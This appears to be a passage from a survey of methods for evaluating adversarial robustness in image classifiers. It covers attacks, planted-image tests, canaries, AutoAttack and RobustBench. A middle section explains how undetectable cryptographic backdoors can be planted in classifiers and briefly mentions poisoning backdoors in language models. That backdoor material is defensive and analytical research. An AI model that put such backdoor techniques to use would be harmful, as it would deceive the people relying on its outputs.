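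The controls are inconclusive because Pintor and colleagues attacked them with plain PGD and the six models only with APGD. Plain PGD took 100 steps of 0.03, enough to move a pixel across its whole range several times. APGD normally bases its first step size on the budget and halves it when progress stalls, but Pintor and colleagues don't explain how they set the step size when there was no budget. The difference between the controls and the six models could therefore come from the attack. Running both attacks on all the models would show whether it does. The samples are also small, and no failures in ten is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

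For the five leaderboard models, an attack badly suited to large budgets seems the more likely explanation. They are ordinary networks with some form of robust training, and nothing in their design should ruin the gradient near the original image. Their accuracies may still be a few points too high. The Stutz model's 90% is more suspicious. The model is trained to give low confidence to images that have moved away from the original, and it rejects low-confidence images, so an ordinary attack can easily end up among rejected images, as it did with deep neural rejection. The 90% figure needs to be tested with an attack designed for that rejection rule.

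### Failures that none of the six detects

Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may exist even when none of the six indicators is triggered. They compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none.

In the adversarially trained control, the attack used steps of 0.03 within a budget of 0.031, so each step covered almost the whole distance from the original image to the edge of the allowed range. The best loss had stopped improving, so the convergence indicator did not trigger. Smaller steps might still have found images that fooled the classifier between the points the attack visited, which would have lowered the robust accuracy below 48%.

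Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe another failure that could pass every check. They ran PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and compared how much successful and failed attacks raised the loss. The successful attacks usually raised it more, but some failed attacks raised it just as much. In the ten failures with the largest rise, the network spread its confidence over several wrong classes, none of which overtook the correct one. Xia and colleagues call these cases gradient traps.

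A high cross-entropy doesn't guarantee a wrong label. With ten classes, the label can be right or wrong at any loss between 0.69 and 2.30. In a trap, the gradient works, the loss is smooth and the run converges, so the indicators for a broken gradient, a rough loss or an unconverged run don't trigger.

Xia and colleagues attacked five adversarially trained networks with 22 losses, including ones aimed at each class in turn, and counted an image as robust only if every attack failed. At an L∞ budget of 0.024, the share of images counted as robust under standard adversarial training fell from 61.9% with cross-entropy alone to 56.5% with all 22 losses. Across the five networks, the drop ranged from 5.1 to 6.1 percentage points. Part of the drop may come simply from running 22 times as many attacks.

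Xia and colleagues also report a final accuracy below 1% for all five networks. Nearly all of the further drop came from allowing changes measured in other norms and changes that shift pixels to new positions. The drop shows that robustness in L∞ doesn't carry over to other kinds of change, but it is little help in estimating how many L∞ fooling images the first attack missed.

### Whether the path of an attack reveals robustness

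Recent work takes more measurements from each attack run. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), for example, tracks the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps to help explain why some training methods make attacks fail. A similarity of 1 means the direction stayed the same, and 0 means the two directions are unrelated.

However, a steady similarity can be misleading. Doldo and colleagues show a run on a CIFAR-10 network in which the similarity between the signs of successive gradients settled near 0.7, meaning that about 85% of the signs stayed the same and 15% flipped. The attack was alternating between two images and would have continued forever.

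In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested whether such measurements can distinguish more robust networks from less robust ones. Durgule trained a small network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, and compared an ordinary version with two adversarially trained ones, using 20-step PGD.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
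|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule recorded the attack's path for 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The average loss curves of the two adversarially trained networks were similar, ending 0.052 apart. Gradient alignment differed between them but did not identify the stronger network. After the first step, the average similarity was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. Durgule reports that the number of steps before the label changed separated the networks most clearly. On the ordinary network, the label usually changed at the first step, while on the most robust one, many images kept their label through all 20.

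The comparison is flawed, though, because the published curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two adversarially trained networks differ by only 2.3 points. The large gap in robustness, 8.4% against 68.2%, is at 0.2. Two networks that are about equally robust at the budget tested would be expected to have similar loss curves. Steps to failure can't separate them by much at 0.1 either, because about 85% of the correctly classified images on one network and 89% on the other survived all 20 steps, even with three restarts.

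Steps to failure also has a built-in advantage over the other two measurements, because the share of images that survive the last step is the attack failure rate. Steps to failure will therefore be wrong whenever the failure rate is. Every image could survive the last step on a network that masks its gradients. The study tested one small design, without masked gradients, on one dataset, so it can't show how any of these measurements behave on such a network.

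## Planted fooling images: could the attack have found one?

The six indicators check for known faults in an attack's run. A more direct check is to plant a fooling image and see whether the attack finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a test. The defended network is changed slightly so that every test image certainly has a fooling image within the budget, and the defence's original attack is then run on the changed network. An attack that misses the planted images can fail even when fooling images exist, so its failures on the real defence are weak evidence of robustness.

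### How to plant a fooling image

In most networks, the last layer computes the logits as weighted sums of features, the numbers that the earlier layers produce. The test leaves the earlier layers alone and gives each test image its own new last layer, with only two classes:

1. Draw many random images within 95% of the budget around the test image. Label these "inner" images and the test image itself 0.
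2. Draw one image at a random corner of the L∞ box, where every pixel value has moved by the full budget. Label it 1.
3. Compute the features of all these images, and train a new last layer to separate the two labels. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original network's.
5. Run the original attack from the test image, and record whether it reaches any image with label 1.

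Step 3 guarantees that a fooling image exists, because the test image gets label 0 and the corner image gets label 1. Step 4 preserves faults that come from the size of the logits, as in defensive distillation. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95 to pass.

Adding inner images makes the test harder, because the new layer then has to give label 0 to more of the box, while adding corner images makes it easier. The tester can also move the border between the two labels towards the corner image, which leaves less room for fooling images. To measure the difficulty, Zimmermann and colleagues run a random search of 400 images inside the box and at its corners. They advise starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack nearly always succeeds. If the random search then succeeds about as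 often, the attack's success is not evidence that it is strong.

Suppose the earlier layers reduce each image to a single number. The test image gives 0, the inner images give values from −2 to 2, and the corner image gives 6. Zimmermann and colleagues place the border 99.9% of the way from 2 to 6, at 5.996, rather than halfway, at 4. Now suppose the defence rounds pixel values, so that the gradient is zero. Plain PGD stays at 0 and fails, although a fooling image is known to exist. PGD with a stand-in gradient may well get past 6, because it can choose the direction in which to change each pixel, while the corner image used random directions.

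One real defence trains the network to keep the features of different classes apart. Its robust accuracy was 32.32% against the original PGD attack, 8.16% against APGD, and 0.71% against an attack called FAB. In tests on this defence, the scores of PGD and APGD fell as the border moved towards the corner image, while FAB's stayed at 1.0.

### Eleven of thirteen evaluations failed

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original attacks on thirteen published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and, for most defences, 999 inner images and one corner image. They then repeated the test with stronger attacks that had broken the defences. All the budgets were measured in the L∞ norm.

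| Defence | Original attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | failed | passed |
| k-winners-take-all | failed | passed |
| Error-correcting codes | failed | passed |
| A replacement for the cross-entropy loss | failed | passed |
| Teacher-guided curriculum training | failed | passed |
| "The Odds are Odd" (detector) | failed | passed |
| ML-LOO (detector) | failed | passed |
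| Mixup inference | failed | failed |
| Restricted hidden space | failed | failed |
| Adversarial interpolation training | failed | failed |
| Honeypots (detector) | failed | failed |
| EMPIR, an ensemble of networks with different numerical precision | passed | passed |
| Feature scattering | passed | passed |

For teacher-guided curriculum training and ML-LOO, the test gave a warning before anyone had broken the defence. The original attack on teacher-guided training scored 0.04. Zimmermann and colleagues then found that its code had not frozen the batch normalisation statistics, which the network uses to rescale values, so the network behaved differently during the attack. Freezing them and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0, and robust accuracy on the real defence fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

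ML-LOO needed two versions of the test because it rejects suspicious images. The regular version plants an image that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, since the detector may rarely reject anything in the new two-class problem. In the inverted version, the attack must find a planted image that the detector rejects. ML-LOO's original attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack, which also copied the features of a normal image, scored 0.99 and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

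The four stronger attacks that failed the test had still broken the defences they targeted. An attack with a low score can therefore still find fooling images on the real network. A low score suggests that a better attack may exist, or that the planted images were harder to find than the natural ones. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that even a good attack can fail if the test is made too hard.

### What a pass leaves open

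The two evaluations that passed were also faulty. EMPIR's attack pushed each image away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label. On images that the network got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake, which raised robust accuracy. The planted-image test can't detect this error because its two-class network gets every starting image right. An attack failure rate computed only on correctly classified images would have avoided the problem.

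The test was too easy when applied to feature scattering. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of images even with 9,999 inner images, so the original attack's pass was weak evidence of its strength.

With only two classes, the test also can't include the gradient traps that Xia and colleagues described, which need several wrong classes. An attack that gets stuck in them on the real network could still pass.

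Natural fooling images may also be harder to find than planted ones because there are fewer of them. The test's border lies close to a randomly chosen corner, so an attack that can choose its direction will often find many images beyond it. A real network may have only a few fooling images, near the edge of the budget, and PGD tended to miss such images when Tjeng and colleagues compared its results with exact answers. All thirteen defences turned out to be weak, so the experiment also doesn't show how the test behaves on a sound evaluation of a robust network. Zimmermann and colleagues call passing the test a necessary condition.

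### Wrong labels planted during training

In November 2026 Yoojin Jung and Sebastian Szyller described a different kind of planting in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. Their canaries are unaltered training images with deliberately wrong labels. After training, the audit runs PGD on the canaries that the network has learned to mislabel, to see whether a small change to the image makes the network predict the true label.

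The audit looks for the weakest images because an average can hide them. A robust accuracy of 90% doesn't measure how small a change fools the classifier on the other 10% of images. Jung and Szyller took the idea from privacy testing, where early studies averaged over all records and underestimated the risk to unusual ones.

To choose the canaries, they first train a reference network on the unaltered data. Let m be the correct class's lead over the runner-up in that network. Each training image gets the score

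m(x) − ε · ‖∇m(x)‖₁

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This is the smallest lead within the budget if m changes along a straight line, by the same reasoning as in the fast gradient sign method. With a lead of 2, a gradient sum of 100 and a budget of 8/255, the score is about −1.1, so the estimate predicts that the label can change. Jung and Szyller give the images with the lowest scores their runner-up label and train the defended network from scratch.

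The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with canaries making up 1% of the training set. MART and TRADES are variants of adversarial training.

| Training | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary test images | Canaries that kept the planted label | Of those, restored to the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
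| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

On the first network, 61.13% of the mislabelled canaries returned to the true label within half the budget. The three networks have similar robust accuracy but differ much more on the canaries.

The 36.82% and 91.10% figures come from different images, and the audit chose its own for being close to a border, so the gap doesn't mean that the ordinary attack missed most of the fooling images. A control experiment shows how much this choice matters. For each of the 500 canaries, Jung and Szyller picked an unaltered training image of the same class with a similar score. The network gave 119 of these the runner-up label anyway, and PGD restored 118 of them, with an average change of 2.82 levels. For the canaries, it restored 307 of 337, with an average change of 3.87 levels. Planting the wrong labels made such mistakes more common but no easier to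 reverse.

Canaries also lack the guarantee of the planted-image test, because nobody knows whether a change within the budget can restore a given canary's true label. When PGD fails on a TRADES canary, there may be no such change, or PGD may have missed it.

For certified defences, the audit can compare certificate sizes. Under randomised smoothing, the certificates covered an average L2 change of 0.449 on ordinary images but only 0.061 on canaries. For a network trained with a form of bound propagation, they covered an average L∞ change of 11.7 colour levels on ordinary images and 2.3 on canaries, and about 4.6% of the audited canaries had no certified range. No attack restored a true label within a certified range, so the audit found no faulty certificate. A certificate guarantees only that the label won't change, so for a canary it guarantees that the label stays wrong.

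### Altered test images

Someone who can alter the test images can make a network look more robust than it is. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Vulnerability of Adversarially Trained Models Against Two-Faced Attacks*. They alternated between finding the change that most raises the loss and adjusting the test image so that the loss stays low even after that change. Altering the images by at most 8/255 raised the measured robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 51.72% to 82.81%. Eight publicly available networks scored between 46.87% and 68.59% on the original images, and between 81.71% and 90.16% on altered ones.

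A stronger attack doesn't correct these figures, because the failures are genuine. If an image is 5 levels from the border and the budget is 8, a fooling image exists. Moving the test image 8 levels further from the border puts it 13 levels away, so there is no longer a fooling image within the budget. Robust accuracy measured with FAB still rose from 48.60% to 77.39%. Zhou and colleagues found that more robust networks tended to be more vulnerable to this manipulation, and that training with a larger budget reduced the effect without removing it. Comparing the test images with the published originals would expose the manipulation.

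### Fooling images that need a secret key

A dishonest builder can hide fooling images from every practical attack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays another company to train a classifier. The company returns one that looks normal but contains a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that works with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can quickly make a slight change to any image so that it gets a different label.

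Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved this, but much of cryptography depends on it. The assumption is enough to build digital signatures, which let the owner of a secret key sign any message and let anyone check the signature with a public key. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key.

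The builder adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier. For example, the classifier might read the lowest bits of 512 pixels in an MNIST digit as a signature of the rest of the image. It gives its usual label if the signature is invalid, as it almost always is, and a different label if the signature is valid. Writing a signature into the image changes each pixel by at most one grey level, so every correctly classified image has a fooling image within one grey level per pixel. If each message has one valid signature, a random guess is right about once in 10^154 tries. PGD does no better, because an almost correct signature has no effect on the label.

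Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, without the secret key, no efficient algorithm, even one that can read the whole network, can find a single image on which the altered classifier differs from the original. If the original classifier had no fooling images, any practical attack on the altered one would have a failure rate of about 100%, although every image would have a fooling image. PGD could still pass the planted-image test on this network, because finding images near a random corner doesn't require the key.

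A careful reader of the network could still notice the signature checker. The second theorem removes this clue for a simple type of two-class network, which computes

label(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos( 2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ) ) )

An honest builder draws the vectors gᵢ at random and trains only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest builder draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a hidden pattern, so that adding the key to any image shifts every cosine by about half a period. This reverses the sign of every term, which changes the label. Telling the patterned vectors from random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which post-quantum cryptography also assumes are hard. If they are, no efficient algorithm can tell the dishonest network from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data.

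An efficient attack that found fooling images noticeably more often in the dishonest network could be used to distinguish it from the honest one, which the theorem rules out. Any efficient attack must therefore have almost the same failure rate on both. The theorem also limits certificates, because no image with a fooling image within the budget can have a valid certificate. An efficient verifier that succeeded on honest networks of this kind could therefore also be used to identify the dishonest ones.

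These theorems show that someone can build such a classifier, not that ordinary training produces one. The builder has to add the checker or choose the random numbers. The broken defences described in earlier sections had more ordinary faults, such as rounded gradients or too few steps, and a better attack exposed them.

### Later constructions and remedies

The second construction works only for networks with one hidden layer, and anyone who sees an image before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to standard image classifiers. They hid a weak signal in the last layers of a trained network and covered it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, their trigger produced the chosen label on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, depending on the network, while accuracy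 fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Their proof of undetectability assumes that finding a sparse pattern in random data is hard, and it compares the altered network with a copy of the original with only the noise added. The builder must still edit the weights to plant these backdoors.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoned training labels can't create the same secrecy. If training on labelled examples teaches a network the rule that triggers a backdoor, a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard to install this way. The result supports the view that hiding fooling images cryptographically requires control of the weights or the training randomness. It gives a tester limited help, because the defender needs examples of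 working triggers to begin with. Kaneko's experiments are also on language models, not image classifiers.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss several remedies. The builder could train the network with random numbers that the client supplied or checked, then prove that the training ran correctly. This takes much more computation and doesn't suit a client who is also paying for the builder's expertise in choosing the method. Training the network further may not help, because a builder can rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged. A form of randomised smoothing can neutralise small changes to an image, but a builder who knows how much noise the client will add can plan for larger changes.

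Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove backdoors without detecting them. Their example is a program that adds two numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, they pick a random number u and have the program compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. Each of the three steps has a 15% chance of error, so the answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

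Their method similarly queries a classifier at random points that each look like ordinary data. Randomised smoothing queries only points near the original image, and a dishonest builder can corrupt that whole neighbourhood. But their method can combine the classifier's answers only if the true labels follow a known kind of simple rule, such as a nearly linear or polynomial function of the input, and nobody has shown that the labels of photographs do.

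## AutoAttack and RobustBench: one standard attack for every model

In most of the faulty evaluations described so far, the people who built a defence also chose the attack and its settings. Croce and Hein (2020) removed that choice with AutoAttack, which they introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack runs the same four attacks against every model, and an image counts as an attack failure only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein fixed the attacks' many internal constants in advance for all datasets, models and norms, so the tester supplies only the model, the images, the norm and the budget.

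### PGD that adjusts its own steps

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD, which normally keeps one step size throughout. Croce and Hein found that the loss then levels off after a few steps, except with very small steps, which didn't give better results either. Their version, called Auto-PGD or APGD, begins with large steps and shortens them when progress slows:

1. Start with a step of 2ε, twice the budget. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous move.
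2. Check progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step if fewer than 75% of the moves since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step stayed the same then.
4. After halving, continue from the best image so far.

With a budget of 8 colour levels, the first step is 16 levels, enough to cross the whole allowed range, and four halvings reduce it to one level. These rules also break the cycles that Doldo and colleagues found in ordinary PGD. An attack that alternates between two images raises the loss on at most half of its moves, so APGD shortens the step at the next check.

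Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but average robust accuracy was only slightly lower under APGD (54.00%) than under the most successful PGD version (54.84%). Replacing cross-entropy with a new loss lowered APGD's figure to 48.53%, so changing the loss mattered much more than changing the step size.

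### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The new loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. Let z_y be the correct class's logit, z_o the largest logit among the other classes, and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎ and z₍₃₎ the three largest logits in order. Then

DLR = −( z_y − z_o ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The top of the fraction is the gap that Carlini and Wagner used, so the loss is positive only when the label is wrong. The bottom removes the scale. If a network multiplies all its logits by a positive number c, the loss becomes

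−( c·z_y − c·z_o ) / ( c·z₍₁₎ − c·z₍₃₎ )

and c cancels. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing either, because both differences stay the same. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give a DLR of −2/4, or −0.5, and so do logits of 500, 300 and 100. Cross-entropy would round to zero for the second set, and so would its gradient, as in defensive distillation.

DLR's denominator also helps with the gradient traps that Xia and colleagues described, in which the logits of several wrong classes rise together but none overtakes that of the correct class. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5 for two images. The other two classes both have logits of 4 for the first image, and 4.5 and 1 for the second. The second image is closer to being misclassified. Cross-entropy is higher for the first image (0.55 against 0.49), but DLR is higher for the second (−0.125 against −1).

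AutoAttack uses cross-entropy for its first APGD run and a targeted form of DLR for its second. The targeted form replaces z_o with the logit z_t of a chosen wrong class:

−( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − ½( z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎ ) )

The targeted attack takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. On a ten-class dataset, that covers every wrong class. Outside MNIST, the targeted attack beat the untargeted one on 35 of 36 networks, although the untargeted attack had five random restarts. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one.

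### A boundary attack and a random search

The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), searches for the smallest change that fools the network. Like DeepFool, it moves the image towards the estimated border with a wrong class, but it then pulls the image part of the way back towards the original. It repeats these steps and keeps the closest image that fools the network. AutoAttack counts that image as a successful attack if it lies within the budget. Scaling up the logits doesn't change the estimated distance to the border, because that distance is the correct class's lead divided by the size of the lead's gradient, and both grow by the same factor.

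The fourth attack, Square, uses only the network's scores, so a zero gradient doesn't affect it. It changes the colours in a randomly placed square of the image, keeps the change if it improves the loss, and continues with smaller squares for up to 5,000 queries.

Square was the strongest of the four attacks on MNIST. It beat all three gradient attacks on eight of nine networks and tied with one of them at 0% accuracy on the ninth. The Mądry group's network kept 90.57% accuracy under either version of APGD and 88.56% under Square. A network trained with TRADES kept 93.58% under the strongest gradient attack and 92.97% under Square. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among their warning signs, so even these two training methods seem to mask gradients a little on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, Square was the weakest of the four attacks against both methods' networks.

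### Testing published defences again

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, plus several randomised defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but one case. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 of the 49 networks, and more than 30 for eight. The table gives five of the CIFAR-10 results, labelled by the first author of each defence. All the budgets are about 8/255 in L∞.

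| Defence | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Wang | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
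| Qin | 86.28% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% | 52.81% |

The Mądry network classifies 8,714 of the 10,000 test images correctly. APGD with DLR failed on 4,428 of them, and the other three attacks fooled the network on 24 of those. All four attacks failed on the remaining 4,404 images, an attack failure rate of 50.5%. Three of the four attacks gave almost the same figure when run alone.

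APGD with cross-entropy fooled the Atzmon network on only 163 of 8,130 images, a failure rate of 98%, because the network's logits are so large that almost every entry of the gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found that dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD work. With all four attacks, the failure rate is 49.5%, which is slightly below the Mądry network's and about half the rate measured with cross-entropy alone.

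The Wang network shows why combining attacks image by image matters. No single attack brought its accuracy below 29.10%, but together they reduced it to 26.93% because they succeeded on different images. The Qin network was the only one in the re-test whose original evaluation found a lower accuracy than AutoAttack did, by 0.03 points. Its inventors had run PGD for 200 steps from 180 starting points, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

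AutoAttack left one MNIST network with certified training at 93.96% accuracy, and a verifier had proved that the network's robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. So at least 99.3% of the images on which AutoAttack failed had no adversarial example within the allowed perturbation. The best gradient attack alone had left 94.88% accuracy. As with the other networks that verifiers can handle, this close agreement may not carry over to networks without certified training.

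### Admission rules and a warning flag

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. They run the test themselves instead of relying on developers' figures, but may temporarily list a model as unverified if its developers haven't shared it. The L∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

A model may enter the RobustBench leaderboard only if its gradients are generally non-zero, it always gives the same output for the same input, and it runs no optimisation loop at test time. Each rule excludes a kind of defence that needs a specially built attack. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often make attacks harder without adding much robustness. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax them if reliable standard tests appear.

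K-winners-take-all, the Xiao defence in the table, meets all three rules, but AutoAttack still overestimated its robustness. FAB failed on every image, and Square did much better than the gradient attacks. When Croce and colleagues ran Square from 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. They then added a general warning to AutoAttack, which appears whenever Square brings robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result, or more than 20 images out of 10,000.

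The warning was justified, and even 7.40% was probably too high, since Tramèr and colleagues reached 0.16% on an adversarially trained network with the same defence. But the warning appears only when Square succeeds where the gradient-based attacks fail, so a defence that defeats all four attacks doesn't trigger it.

RobustBench describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary on its website, and invites outsiders to submit stronger attack results. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced. For the model that led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in October 2020, the two figures were 65.88% and 65.87%.

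### How much each attack adds

*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each part of AutoAttack contributes by adding the attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. It tested four networks, three with adversarial training and one that used k-winners-take-all. The accuracies below are calculated from the paper's attack success rates, and the query counts are for the WideResNet.

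| Attacks run | Queries per image | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | K-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 196 | 71.4% | 61.2% | 59.7% | 35.7% |
| Plus APGD, DLR | 1,440 | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% | 24.4% |
| Plus FAB | 3,290 | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 24.4% |
| Plus Square | 6,683 | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 13.5% |

On the WideResNet, FAB and Square used 78% of the queries and found no new adversarial examples. Starting from a random point instead of the original image changed success rates by at most 0.3 percentage points on the three adversarially trained networks. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on ordinary robust models, and all four attacks when a tester suspects gradient masking.

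Leaving out Square does save computation, but it also removes a check on whether the other attacks have overestimated robustness. On k-winners-take-all, the two APGD attacks alone would have left 24.4% accuracy, and the tester would have had no result from Square to show that this figure was too high. Running Square on a few hundred of the surviving images would probably be a better compromise, because it would keep most of the saving and still reveal a gap this large.

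### The leading scores in 2020 and 2026

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish a table of results with the RobustBench software. The comparison below uses the table's leading L∞ entries in 2026 and the best entries from 2020, with failure rates calculated from the accuracies.

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 72.3% |
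| CIFAR-10, 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet, 2020 | 68.46% | 38.14% | 55.7% |
| ImageNet, 2026 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 75.9% |

Robust accuracy rose by 21.5 points on ImageNet and 7.8 on CIFAR-10. About 6 of the 21.5 points come from higher clean accuracy, and the rest from attacks failing more often on images the network classifies correctly. Progress has since slowed or moved elsewhere. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

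Robust models are also still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 99.50% clean accuracy, almost six points higher than that of the most robust model. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in the L∞ ranking average 12 points below the ordinary model.

Small differences at the top of the leaderboard mean little. The ImageNet scores appear to come from 5,000 images, the number in the software's example, so the 0.12-point gap between the first two entries would be six images.

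### A modification that leads only under AutoAttack

Bunzel ranks the models by AutoAttack alone, and this changes which model comes first. In all four rankings, the leader is a network with MeanSparse, a modification applied after training that removes small variations in a network's features around their average values. In the RobustBench software's tables, the same networks have lower scores, and each ranks below an unmodified network of the same architecture.

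| Ranking | MeanSparse under AutoAttack alone | MeanSparse in RobustBench's tables | Same architecture without MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.56% |

For older models, the software's tables match the leaderboard's lowest known accuracies, not AutoAttack's figures, so the lower MeanSparse scores most likely come from additional attacks. If so, MeanSparse raised AutoAttack's failure rate by two or three points without making the networks more robust. This may be because removing small variations makes parts of the network flat, which would set some gradients to zero.

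The corrected order isn't certain either. The MeanSparse networks seem to have been tested with a more thorough attack than AutoAttack, and the unmodified networks may not have been. Such an attack might lower the unmodified networks' scores too.

This kind of error is most likely at the top of a ranking, because a model can reach first place among 98 by being the one on which the attack works worst.

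### Dummy classes

The MeanSparse scores were a few points too high. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, describe a defence called DUCAT, for which AutoAttack's figure was almost 30 points too high. DUCAT gives a network twice as many outputs as there are classes. Each real class y has a dummy class, y + K, where K is the number of real classes. Training teaches the network to label an ordinary picture of a cat "cat" and an altered one "dummy cat". When the network is in use, a final step changes "dummy cat" back to "cat".

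The classifier therefore makes an error only if some other class beats both the true class and its dummy:

max( z_y, z_(y+K) ) < the largest logit among all other classes

AutoAttack's objective is only to push z_y below some other logit, and the dummy's logit is the easiest to raise because the network was trained to raise it for altered images. Suppose a picture of a cat starts with logits of 6 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog", and the attack changes them to 2, 5 and 3. This meets the objective, since "cat" no longer has the highest logit, but the classifier's final answer is still "cat". Targeting "dog" doesn't solve the problem, because the targeted loss compares "dog" only with "cat", and "dog" is already ahead by 3 to 2.

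Yu and colleagues' attack lowers both logits at once. Its loss is

w · L(z, y) + (1 − w) · L(z, y + K)

where L is cross-entropy, computed on logits rescaled so that the top one leads by 1. The weight w depends on which of the two logits is larger:

w = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −c · ( z_y − z_(y+K) ) ) )

The attack worked best with c around 2. In the example, "cat" now trails "dummy cat" by 3, so w is 0.002 and the attack works almost entirely on lowering "dummy cat". When the two are level, w is 0.5 and the attack lowers both equally. A very large c, which makes the attack switch abruptly from one to the other, gave worse results.

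The table shows robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 for networks that combine dummy classes with three forms of adversarial training.

| Images and training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Adapted attack, 100 steps | Adapted attack, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
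| CIFAR-100, standard | 70.71% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
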